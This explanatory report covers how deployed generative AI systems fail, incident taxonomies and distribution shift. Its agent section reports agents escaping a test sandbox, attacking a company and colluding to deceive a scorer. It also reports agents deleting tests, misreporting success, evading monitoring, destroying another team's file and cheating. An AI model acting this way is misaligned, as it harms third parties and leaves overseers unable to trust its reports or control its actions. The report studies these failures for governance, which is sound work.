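# How deployed generative AI models fail, and what their failures require of governance

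## What is a deployed generative model, and what counts as a failure?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio, video or code after training on large amounts of existing material. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Companies and public bodies also build these models into their own services.

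The systems are capable but uneven. One that passes a law exam may invent a court case, or perform worse in a language that is rare in its training data. When a system fails, any of several organisations may have caused the failure, and most of them cannot see what the others did. Governance covers the laws, standards, contracts and company rules that people use to prevent such failures or decide who is accountable for them.

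### How a developer makes a model

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each simple processing unit in a network acts on the next. A training program sets a text model's weights automatically, using a task called next-token prediction. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the weights.

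The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so training adjusts the weights to give real text a higher probability. Developers call this stage pre-training and run it over trillions of tokens. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

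Pre-training produces a model that continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it into something like an assistant by training it further on a smaller, selected set of good answers, or on scores that people or other models gave to its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, more of the progress has come from this later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. The finished system answers a question one token at a time, usually picking each token partly by chance and adding it to the text before predicting the next.

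Nobody ever writes down what the model should output for each input. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out early on that, as a result, a model's specific abilities and outputs are hard to foresee, even though its average prediction error falls predictably as developers scale up training.

### What surrounds the model in use

People rarely use a model on its own. Suppose a customer types a question into a company's chat window. Software places a system prompt before the question, which is a set of standing instructions that the customer does not normally see. A retrieval component may search a store of documents and add the closest passages. A router may send the request to one of several models. Filters, often small models themselves, check the question or the draft answer and can block either.

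*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides this deployed system into layers. The model layer consists of the weights. The system layer consists of prompts, filters, retrieval, routing and tools. The surface layer covers differences between ways of accessing the system, such as a chatbot and an API, the channel through which other companies' software sends requests. A company could change the system its customers use by replacing a filter, without changing the weights.

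Abraham and Bucknall argue that governance rules mostly apply to the model layer, although many changes after release happen in the system layer. They studied nine developers' services through public documents and ordinary API access. None of the nine disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken. An outsider who tests such a service therefore tests the whole stack, and often cannot tell which part produced a bad answer.

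### The parties, and an example

The chain begins with the people who wrote, photographed or coded the training material, usually with no thought of AI. Collectors copy this material, often from large parts of the web, and package it as datasets. A developer (the "provider" in EU law) trains the model. A host runs the model on its servers and answers requests. A deployer puts the model to use in a product or decision, and users type in their questions. A third party is someone who never used the system but is affected by its output. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it both trains and hosts models. Different companies can also fill them, as when Amazon's Bedrock hosts models from other developers.

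In a hypothetical example, a housing association runs a tenant-advice assistant on its website. It pays a host for access to a model that another company developed, and it has written a system prompt and loaded its tenancy handbook into a retrieval component. One evening, a tenant who lets out her spare room asks how much notice she must give her lodger. The handbook gives the correct period, which in this example is 28 days. The assistant answers seven days, in the same even tone as its other answers, and she tells the lodger to leave within a week.

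| Party | Part in the example | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Wrote web pages and forum posts about renting | Their own pages | Whether the developer trained on them |
| Developer | Trained the model | Training data, weights, its own test results | The association's handbook and its tenants' conversations |
| Host | Runs the model and answers requests | Requests, answers, the version and settings it runs | The training data, or whether an answer fits the tenancy |
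| Deployer (the association) | Wrote the prompt, supplied the handbook, put the assistant online | Its prompt, its handbook, the conversation logs | Weights, training data, the host's routing and filters |
| User (the tenant) | Asked the question and acted on the answer | The chat window | The prompt, the retrieved passages, the model version |
| Third party (the lodger) | Never used the assistant | The tenant's demand to leave | That an AI system played any part |

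Real contracts divide this knowledge differently, and some hosts keep no record of conversations. But in the example, the person with the most at stake has less information than anyone else involved.

### Failure, harm, risk and incident

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) found no agreed definitions of harm, failure and risk in the AI research literature. Distinguishing the three helps because a measure that prevents a failure may do nothing for someone already harmed.

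A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or its use, goes wrong. Here it is a hallucination, a false statement that the system presents as fact. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) defines harm as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, in this case the lodger's loss of a home. It defines risk as the magnitude and likelihood of harm, so the risk existed before the tenant typed anything. An incident is a single reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. If the lodger never complains, the harm is still real, but no database records it as an incident.

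Failure and harm can also occur separately. If the tenant had checked the handbook, the assistant would still have failed, but nobody would have been hurt. The lodger might still have lost the room, four weeks later, if the assistant had answered 28 days, and no part of the system would have failed.

Li and colleagues use a wider term, "sociotechnical failure mode", which covers the conduct of users and creators as well as the technology. When people put AI-generated falsehoods before a court, Li and colleagues record both a hallucination and improper use, since somebody should have checked. This breadth is useful for governance because the easiest remedy may be to change what users do. But the term also, oddly, counts a fraudster's success with a voice-cloning tool as a failure mode, even if the tool worked exactly as its makers intended.

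### Where "failure mode" comes from, and where the method stops working

The term "failure mode" comes from reliability engineering. *Failure Mode*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, gives the example of a capacitor, which can fail open, fail short or drift from its rated value. Each is a separate failure mode with its own effect on the circuit.

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, turns such lists into a procedure. The US armed forces described it in 1949. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed", as distinct from its cause and effect. Analysts define the system and diagram how its parts depend on each other. They list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects of each failure from the part up to the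 whole system. They grade the worst possible consequence, from "minor" (an unscheduled repair) to "catastrophic" (a death or the loss of an aircraft), and record how an operator would notice the fault and what would correct it.

A common version adds arithmetic. Analysts score severity (*S*), likelihood of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*) from 1 to 10, and multiply them into a risk priority number:

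RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

A fault that is severe (9), rare (2) and hard to detect (8) scores 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. A nuisance (4) that is frequent (6) and easy to notice (2) scores 48, so it is addressed later.

The method depends on knowing what the right output is. The 1980 standard requires a definition of failure in terms of "performance parameters and allowable limits for each specified output", such as the pressure range of a brake line. A general-purpose model has no list of specified outputs. This is a greater obstacle than the standard's exclusion of software, because engineers have since adapted the method to software.

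*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that such a list would have to supply: a description of what the task should accomplish and a way to verify the result. The equation *x*³ − *x* = 0 provides both, since anyone can substitute −1, 0 or 1 and check. Ordinary requests often provide neither. In one example, a user asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris and receives a flight time between Italy and France. She meant the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but did not say so, and her request alone does not determine whether the system failed.

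Developers have tried to fill the gap with long documents about how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's document, the only detailed public one they had found at the time. They generated requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user with a board meeting coming up asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Three AI models then judged whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with the document.

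By majority vote, the judges flagged all five models on 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the models had disagreed strongly. A closer reading of such cases found principles that contradict each other. Any two judges reached the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.42. These figures do not measure failure in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built the requests to be hard and judge models can err. They still suggest that a published specification may not always settle what counts as a failure.

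Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in 2022. Most liked the order that FMEA would bring, but they questioned how it could work for a language model with no defined application, or with many. One researcher pointed out that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries inside the network, so an analyst has no parts to list. Another could not tell whether a feared outcome was 10% or 90% likely. The interviewees also considered System Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the losses people care about and maps who controls what, and through what feedback. An analyst who applied it to the housing association would quickly see that no one gets feedback from the lodger. The practitioners worried about undefined applications with this method too.

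Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, think the contrast with ordinary software is exaggerated. Much conventional software is opaque in practice, changes without notice and never had a precise specification, and engineers judge it by whether it is fit for its purpose. They propose the same test for generative AI, with stricter checks where the consequences are serious and human oversight is limited. This seems right, and it shows which part of FMEA can still be used. Nobody can list the correct outputs of a general-purpose model, but the association can require any notice period in an output to match its handbook, and test for that. It cannot do the same for tact, or for when to refer a tenant to a lawyer. The deployer therefore has most of the responsibility for defining failure, even though it can see little of the model.

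Current adaptations keep FMEA's vocabulary and widen its scope. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links failures in data, models, tools, human organisation and governance to their causes, observable signals and controls. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the system's operation. Investigators can use such lists to see where to look, but someone must still decide, for each use, how much error is acceptable.

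### Failure surfaces

A failure surface is a part of a system or its supply chain where failures arise and can be observed. Discussions of generative AI usually name four.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to train or test a model and the inputs it receives in use. For example, a tenant may write in a language that was rare in the training data, or ask about a rule that changed last month.

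Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it. For most models that record is opaque, because developers gather web text through pipelines that outsiders cannot inspect and nobody can curate trillions of tokens by hand, as *Who is Responsible?* (2025) explains. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright along the supply chain, notes that provenance is also often poorly documented on the web itself.

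Outputs are non-deterministic when one unchanged system gives different answers to the same input. Two tenants could type the same question, and one could get the answer "28 days" and the other "seven days". Liability chains are unclear when several companies contributed to an answer and the injured person cannot tell which one to pursue, as in the lodger's case.

Of these four, a tester can measure distribution shift and non-determinism in a system's outputs. Missing provenance and unclear liability seldom show in any single answer, and people discover them when they try to trace an error or claim compensation.

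Given the evidence, false statements, bias and silent updates should also count as failures. Li and colleagues coded 499 public incidents, in which hallucination appears 56 times and poor-quality training data, a category that includes data reflecting social biases, appears 25 times. Their 14 failure modes include no category for non-determinism or silent updates. This absence is only weak evidence that the two problems are rare, because an incident report describes one event, and both problems show only when someone compares several answers.

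A silent update is a change to a deployed system that alters its behaviour without public disclosure. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) treats non-determinism and version changes under one heading, but they call for different checks. Asking the same question twenty times in an hour can expose random variation. Detecting an update requires a dated record of earlier answers or a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of their nine developers let an outsider confirm that the system in service was the one in its published safety tests. If the housing association tested its assistant in March, it may be unable to tell whether the same system is advising tenants in June.

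## What harms have been recorded, and how are they classified?

Researchers began classifying the harms of language models before they had many incidents to count, so the early lists rest largely on argument and laboratory results. They can now check those lists against public databases of reported incidents, although these databases have large gaps.

### The main classifications

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that building ever larger language models caused problems that test scores did not measure. Training used a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were unlikely to benefit from the models. Web text over-represented some groups' views, and developers were collecting more of it than they could document. The paper also warned that readers would tend to find meaning in fluent model output that, in their view,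 had none behind it. Bender and colleagues were warning of harms more than classifying them, but they traced those harms to choices developers make long before anyone uses a model.

*Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) grouped 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from how people relate to conversational systems, and economic and environmental harm. A 2022 version separated the risks that researchers had already observed from those they only anticipated.

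*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal et al., 2024) uses six similar areas for systems that also produce images, audio and video. In these systems, harm can come from a combination of outputs. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless next to a picture of a skunk, but may be harassment next to one of a group of people.

In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues added three layers at which to look for harm. The capability layer covers what a system outputs, so a tester of the housing association's assistant would check whether it gives the right notice period. The human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, so she would watch whether tenants believe a wrong answer or open the handbook. The systemic layer covers wider effects on society, so she would look for a rise in unlawful evictions as such assistants spread. Rauh and colleagues sorted more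 than 200 safety evaluations from 2018 to 2023 by these layers and found that most examined outputs in isolation.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2023) defines harms from the viewpoint of the people affected, as the "adverse lived experiences" that a system causes once it is in use. Drawing on a review of computing research, it sorts them into five types: demeaning representation, unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some groups, harm to relations between people, and damage to society. Under this definition, a speech recogniser that mistranscribes someone because of their accent harms them even if they lose no money.

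Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI risk repository* that people have used the same word for different AI risks and different words for the same risk. Their repository, a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Its fourth version added nine of those frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

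The repository classifies each risk in two ways. A causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the second, a domain scheme with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The lodger's case would count as an unintentional, post-deployment risk caused by an AI system, in the subdomain "false or misleading information".

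A count of entries in the repository measures what experts have written about, which may differ from what happens. MIT Sloan reported that, in an early version, AI systems caused 51% of the risks and humans caused 34%, while 65% of the risks arose after deployment. For comparison, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had 869 incidents labeled with the MIT scheme by May 2025. AI systems caused 56% of these and humans caused 43%.

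The timing differs much more, since 96% of the incidents are labeled "post-deployment". This is nearly unavoidable in a list of events, because an incident usually becomes visible when people use a system, even if its cause was a decision about training data years earlier.

### What 499 incidents contain

Li and colleagues linked each harm to a failure and to the people it affected. They took incidents from two collections with human-reviewed submissions, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which covers AI, algorithms and automation. They left out the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly. They then filtered the combined list by hand for cases in which a generative system was at fault.

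For each of the remaining 499 incidents, two of the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two affected groups, up to two harms and every failure mode that applied. They adapted their list of harms from earlier taxonomies, including Weidinger's. For failure modes, they started with a list that Raji and colleagues had derived from 283 AI incidents. That list covered engineering faults, but many of the new incidents depended on what users had done, so Li and colleagues had to add failure modes related to use.

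Li and colleagues ended with 41 types of harm in 12 categories. Harms to autonomy appear most often, 178 times, and consist mainly of impersonation (108) and the loss of copyright or of control over one's likeness (69). Political and economic harms appear 106 times, nearly all of them political manipulation, and misinformation appears 84 times. Physical harms appear nine times, five of them under "loss of life". The one harm they had not found in earlier work was "overburdening ecosystems" (26). For example, several magazines closed their online submissions after a flood of poor AI-written stories.

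The 14 failure modes fall into four groups, according to the stage at which each arises:

| Stage | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
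| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities or limits (3) |

The four totals add up to 540, more than the number of incidents, because one incident can involve several failures. Malicious use, in which someone uses the system to hurt others, appears in 40% of incidents. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use" means using AI where other people expected human work, as when an AI-generated picture won an art competition at a state fair. "Contested use" covers disputes over whether anyone used AI at all, including false accusations against students. Breaches of "contextual norms" include gibberish.

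How a system fails depends heavily on what it produces. Text systems account for 219 of the incidents, and hallucination is common among these. For images, audio, video and mixed output, the most common failure is malicious use. Impersonators have defrauded companies by faking their executives' voices, and other users have made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make such images, it used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion.

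### Why most of the harm fell on third parties

Most of the incidents harmed people, organisations or communities that had not used the system. All but one of the harms to autonomy fell on someone other than the user, and all but one of the political and economic harms fell on society at large. Only reputational harms tended to fall on users or on the companies behind the systems.

The failure modes largely explain why harm often falls on people other than the user. Malicious users often intend to harm someone else. Undisclosed use misleads readers, editors or teachers. Problematic data collection affects the writers, artists and web users whose material developers took. Of the four most frequent failure modes, only hallucination mostly harms the person who asked the question, and even then it can harm others, as it does the lodger.

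People who choose to use a risky product normally accept some of the risk, which gives them a reason to demand a safer one. Li and colleagues conclude that this incentive is weaker for generative AI, because users get most of the benefit while other people bear most of the recorded harm. Those other people are not customers, and often their only remedy is a slow lawsuit. A developer that listens only to its customers will therefore hear little about the most common harms. Tests at the capability layer, which Rauh and colleagues found to be the most common kind, mostly address harms to users.

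An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024), which examined 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, found the opposite. By Li and colleagues' account, the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and most involved no malice. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the technology. This is plausible, because many older systems score, sort or steer, so their errors affect the people dealing directly with them, while generative systems make material that people can send anywhere. Like Li and colleagues, Hutiri and colleagues (2024) found in a study of speech generators that most harms affected someone other than the user.

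But the two large studies also differ in method. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify their incidents, whereas Li and colleagues read and classified theirs themselves. Definitions may matter too. If a face-recognition camera misidentifies a passer-by, one researcher might count her as interacting with the system and another might not. Finding out how much of the reversal comes from the technology would require coding both kinds of incident under one scheme.

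### How far the counts can be trusted

Li and colleagues warn that their data probably do not represent the range or frequency of real-world harm. Public databases depend on what people notice and choose to report. Deepfakes make good news stories, but companies have little reason to publicise the faults they find in development, and employees who use AI against the rules tend to hide it.

People also cannot report failures they do not recognise. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States. Most knew about failures that show in a system's output, such as hallucination, but many were unaware of failures that occur earlier, such as problematic data collection. Given this, 86 seems a surprisingly high number of incidents of problematic data collection. Lawsuits by authors and artists may be the reason,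 since a court case makes a hidden practice public.

Reporting bias probably affects the finding about third parties as well. A user who receives a wrong answer may try again without reporting it, while a faked video of a politician reaches the newspapers. The share of harm that falls on users could therefore be higher than it is among recorded incidents, though nobody knows by how much.

Slow harms are almost absent from the 499 incidents. Addiction, over-reliance and job loss each appear once, and environmental harm appears twice. These counts don't measure how common such harms are, because both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it should be sudden. A person who gradually loses a skill, or an illustrator whose commissions dwindle over two years, has no such event to report. Li and colleagues note that slow harms may fall mainly on users,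 which would again change the balance.

The totals also mix harms that happened with harms that might have happened, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report did not establish whether anyone had suffered harm. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. The coders could not know whether the advice was wrong, so they treated it as wrong and recorded significant harm. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe. They judged severity partly by how many people a harm reached, which favours harms to society over harms to a single user.

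It is also unclear how consistently the two coders applied their categories. They trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed beforehand. There is some evidence that the categories overlap. For the 2026 survey, Li and colleagues wrote 24 short scenarios, each to illustrate one failure mode, and asked eight experts to classify them. By consensus, the experts assigned two scenarios to a different failure mode from the one intended, and four scenarios had other plausible failure modes. Real incidents are presumably harder to code, because they were not written to fit a category.

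Finally, the study counts incidents without measuring how much the systems were used. Fifty-six incidents of hallucination could reflect a rare fault in a heavily used product or a common fault that people seldom report. The study is therefore good evidence that certain harms occur and that certain failures accompany them, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Li and colleagues do not claim that the failures caused the harms.

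### What incident records miss about agents

If the housing association let its assistant send letters and change tenancy records, the assistant would be an agent, a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of actions. An agent can do damage even when it says nothing false. It can also reward hack, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

The MIT scheme has a subdomain for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their users, which includes reward hacking. In May 2025, 270 of the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database were in the wider domain of AI safety, failures and limitations. Of those, 252 concerned a lack of capability or robustness, so at most 18 could have belonged to the subdomain for conflicting goals.

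Larger cases came in the summer of 2026. Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of the agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

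Incident databases would probably list the July attack as one event, and it fits poorly into Li and colleagues' 14 failure modes. "Malicious use" is wrong because no person used the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the problem was not a hallucination. "Failure of safety guardrails" comes closest but leaves out the coordination among the agents.

Newer collections use categories designed for agents. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which it judges that an agent deliberately departed from what users wanted. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to conceal its actions). Twenty-five of the cases involve both.

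Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* draws on 3,607 user reports from the code-sharing site GitHub and two discussion forums. "Overeagerness" is the most common label (1,566 reports), and 622 reports describe destructive actions. About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor damage, and 121 describe severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model assigned the labels. Still, most of these events are too small to make the news, so databases that rely on press coverage would probably miss them.

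Neither collection gives a rate, which would require examining every session in a sample, including those where nothing went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) did this for 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from a public dataset and from use within the research organisation Transluce. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete, so a user who trusted the report would not have known there was an incident to submit.

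Controlled tests allow comparisons between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the average share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal reports that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

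| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is wide enough that a deployer's choice of model could matter more than most of its other precautions. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because each model was tested on only a few scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to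 instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads.

These percentages come from Gray Swan's scenarios, and the rate in everyday work could be quite different. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the items are. It pays for the public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Testers also use different definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It calls its results lower-bound estimates because the model that checks the agents' records can miss cases.

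How often a model cheats may also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others. A deployer that tests one agent alone could therefore badly underestimate how often a team will cheat.

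## What happens when use differs from training and testing?

One example of distribution shift is a team of agents that cheats more than a single agent did in testing. Such shifts take several forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* stand for an input, such as a tenant's question, and *y* for the right output. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of meeting each pair. Distribution shift means that *p*(*x*, *y*) in training or testing differs from *p*(*x*, *y*) in use. The joint distribution is a product of two parts:

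*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how common each input is, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the right output for that input.

In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) does not. More of the housing association's tenants might start writing in Portuguese, for example, but the notice period is the same in any language. In concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. If a new law lengthens the notice period from 28 days to 35, the correct answer to the same question changes.

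Label shift is easier to see if the joint distribution is split the other way, as *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*). Some right answers become more or less common, so *p*(*y*) changes, while *p*(*x* | *y*), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. During a heatwave, heatstroke accounts for more of the messages a medical chatbot receives, although its symptoms have not changed. A system tuned in winter would probably suggest heatstroke too rarely.

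A tester can handle covariate shift by adding questions in Portuguese or giving them more weight, because the answer key is still correct. For label shift, the tester needs a new estimate of how common each answer is. After a concept shift, the answer key is out of date, so an old test would mark "35 days" wrong.

These definitions suit a classifier whose makers can examine its training data. They are harder to apply to a generative model, because its training data are vast and usually closed to outsiders. Even the developer may not know how often the data include questions like the tenant's. Training also runs in stages on different data, so there is no single training distribution to compare with use. The meaning of *y* is also unclear. In pre-training, *y* is the next token of an existing text, but the tenant wants correct advice, which could be worded in many ways.

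A deployer can still compare its tests with its own logs. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes judging a whole deployed system *s* against a "deployment profile" *d*, which includes the requests the system receives, its budget and the human oversight available. It writes the probability of failure type *k* as *p*ₖ(*s*, *d*), so a failure rate always belongs to a particular deployment, and a rate from a developer's test may not hold for the association's website. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not measure whether it improves decisions.

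### How the language mix changes a score

Suppose the association's assistant answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 70% in another language. The developer's test is 90% English, but only 40% of the tenants' questions are in English. The overall accuracies are:

Test: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

Use: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

The model is the same in both lines. Based on the test score, the association would expect 75 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, but it would get 200, of which 180 would go to tenants who did not write in English.

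The 12.5-point fall is the change in the English share (50 percentage points) multiplied by the accuracy gap between the languages (25 points). A deployer can therefore predict the result for any mix of users if it knows the accuracy for each language, but not from the 92.5% figure alone. Publishing results by language would take a developer little extra work, since it must already have scored the individual answers.

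This correction assumes the 70% holds in use, which it may not. If the testers translated their questions from English, they could miss problems that mainly affect tenants from abroad, such as foreign identity documents. The size of the gap also varies by language and model, so the association would need to test the languages its tenants use. Equal accuracy would still not rule out prejudice against speakers of a dialect.

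### Facts that change after training

A model's weights reflect text collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff. If the cutoff is in March and the law on notice periods changes in June, the weights cannot contain the new rule. Retraining in July may not fully solve this, because the web would hold years of pages about the old rule and only a few weeks of pages about the new one.

Abbas and colleagues give the example of a supplier whose return policy changes often. They argue that an operator should keep such facts in documents that the system retrieves when someone asks, rather than in the model's memory. The operator can then update, date and inspect the evidence. But the system can still give a wrong answer if a document is out of date, the retrieved passage doesn't fit the question well or someone has tampered with the index, and the citations may make that answer look more trustworthy.

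Retrieval therefore lets the deployer fix a problem that only the developer could fix before, provided somebody keeps the handbook current. Even a current handbook may not be enough, since in the lodger's case the handbook was right and the assistant's answer was still wrong. Answers can also go wrong when the facts stay the same but the developer changes the model.

### Specialist questions and the format of a test

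Tests of medical triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, show how much a result can depend on the way testers ask. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers in that study required the model to answer with a single letter from A to D, prohibited clarifying questions and told it to use only the information in the message. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the failure came from this format.

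In one asthma case, researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to answer with a letter and 25 times when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

Six models showed the opposite pattern on the 60 cases from the earlier study. They gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, 78.7% when they gave free-text answers to the same facts in a patient's words, and 84.4% when they had to answer the patient's words with a letter. On the four clearest emergencies, their advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time in free text. All the free-text answers scored as failures in those emergencies told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as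 "within 24–48 hours".

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 51.6% figure did not reproduce consistently across models. They give good evidence that format matters, but they could not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not rule out a problem there. The 51.6% also pooled 16 variants of each emergency, and they ran only one variant of each. The main lesson for deployers is that a test can make a system look worse than it is as well as better, and that a triage score is hard to interpret without the prompt and the scoring rules.

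### Long conversations

Most tests give a model the whole task in one message, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measures the effect of this difference by splitting 600 test instructions into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

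A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model scored lower on every task than when it received the full instruction at once, and the average drop was 39%.

Rewording explains little of this loss. When a single message listed all the pieces, the models kept 95.1% of their original score. The loss also did not require many turns. In a smaller experiment, two models did much worse when the instruction was split across just two messages.

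Laban and Hayashi then ran each instruction ten times to separate a model's aptitude, defined as its 90th-percentile score, from its unreliability, defined as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success varied much more from run to run. They tended to propose a full answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on their own mistakes.

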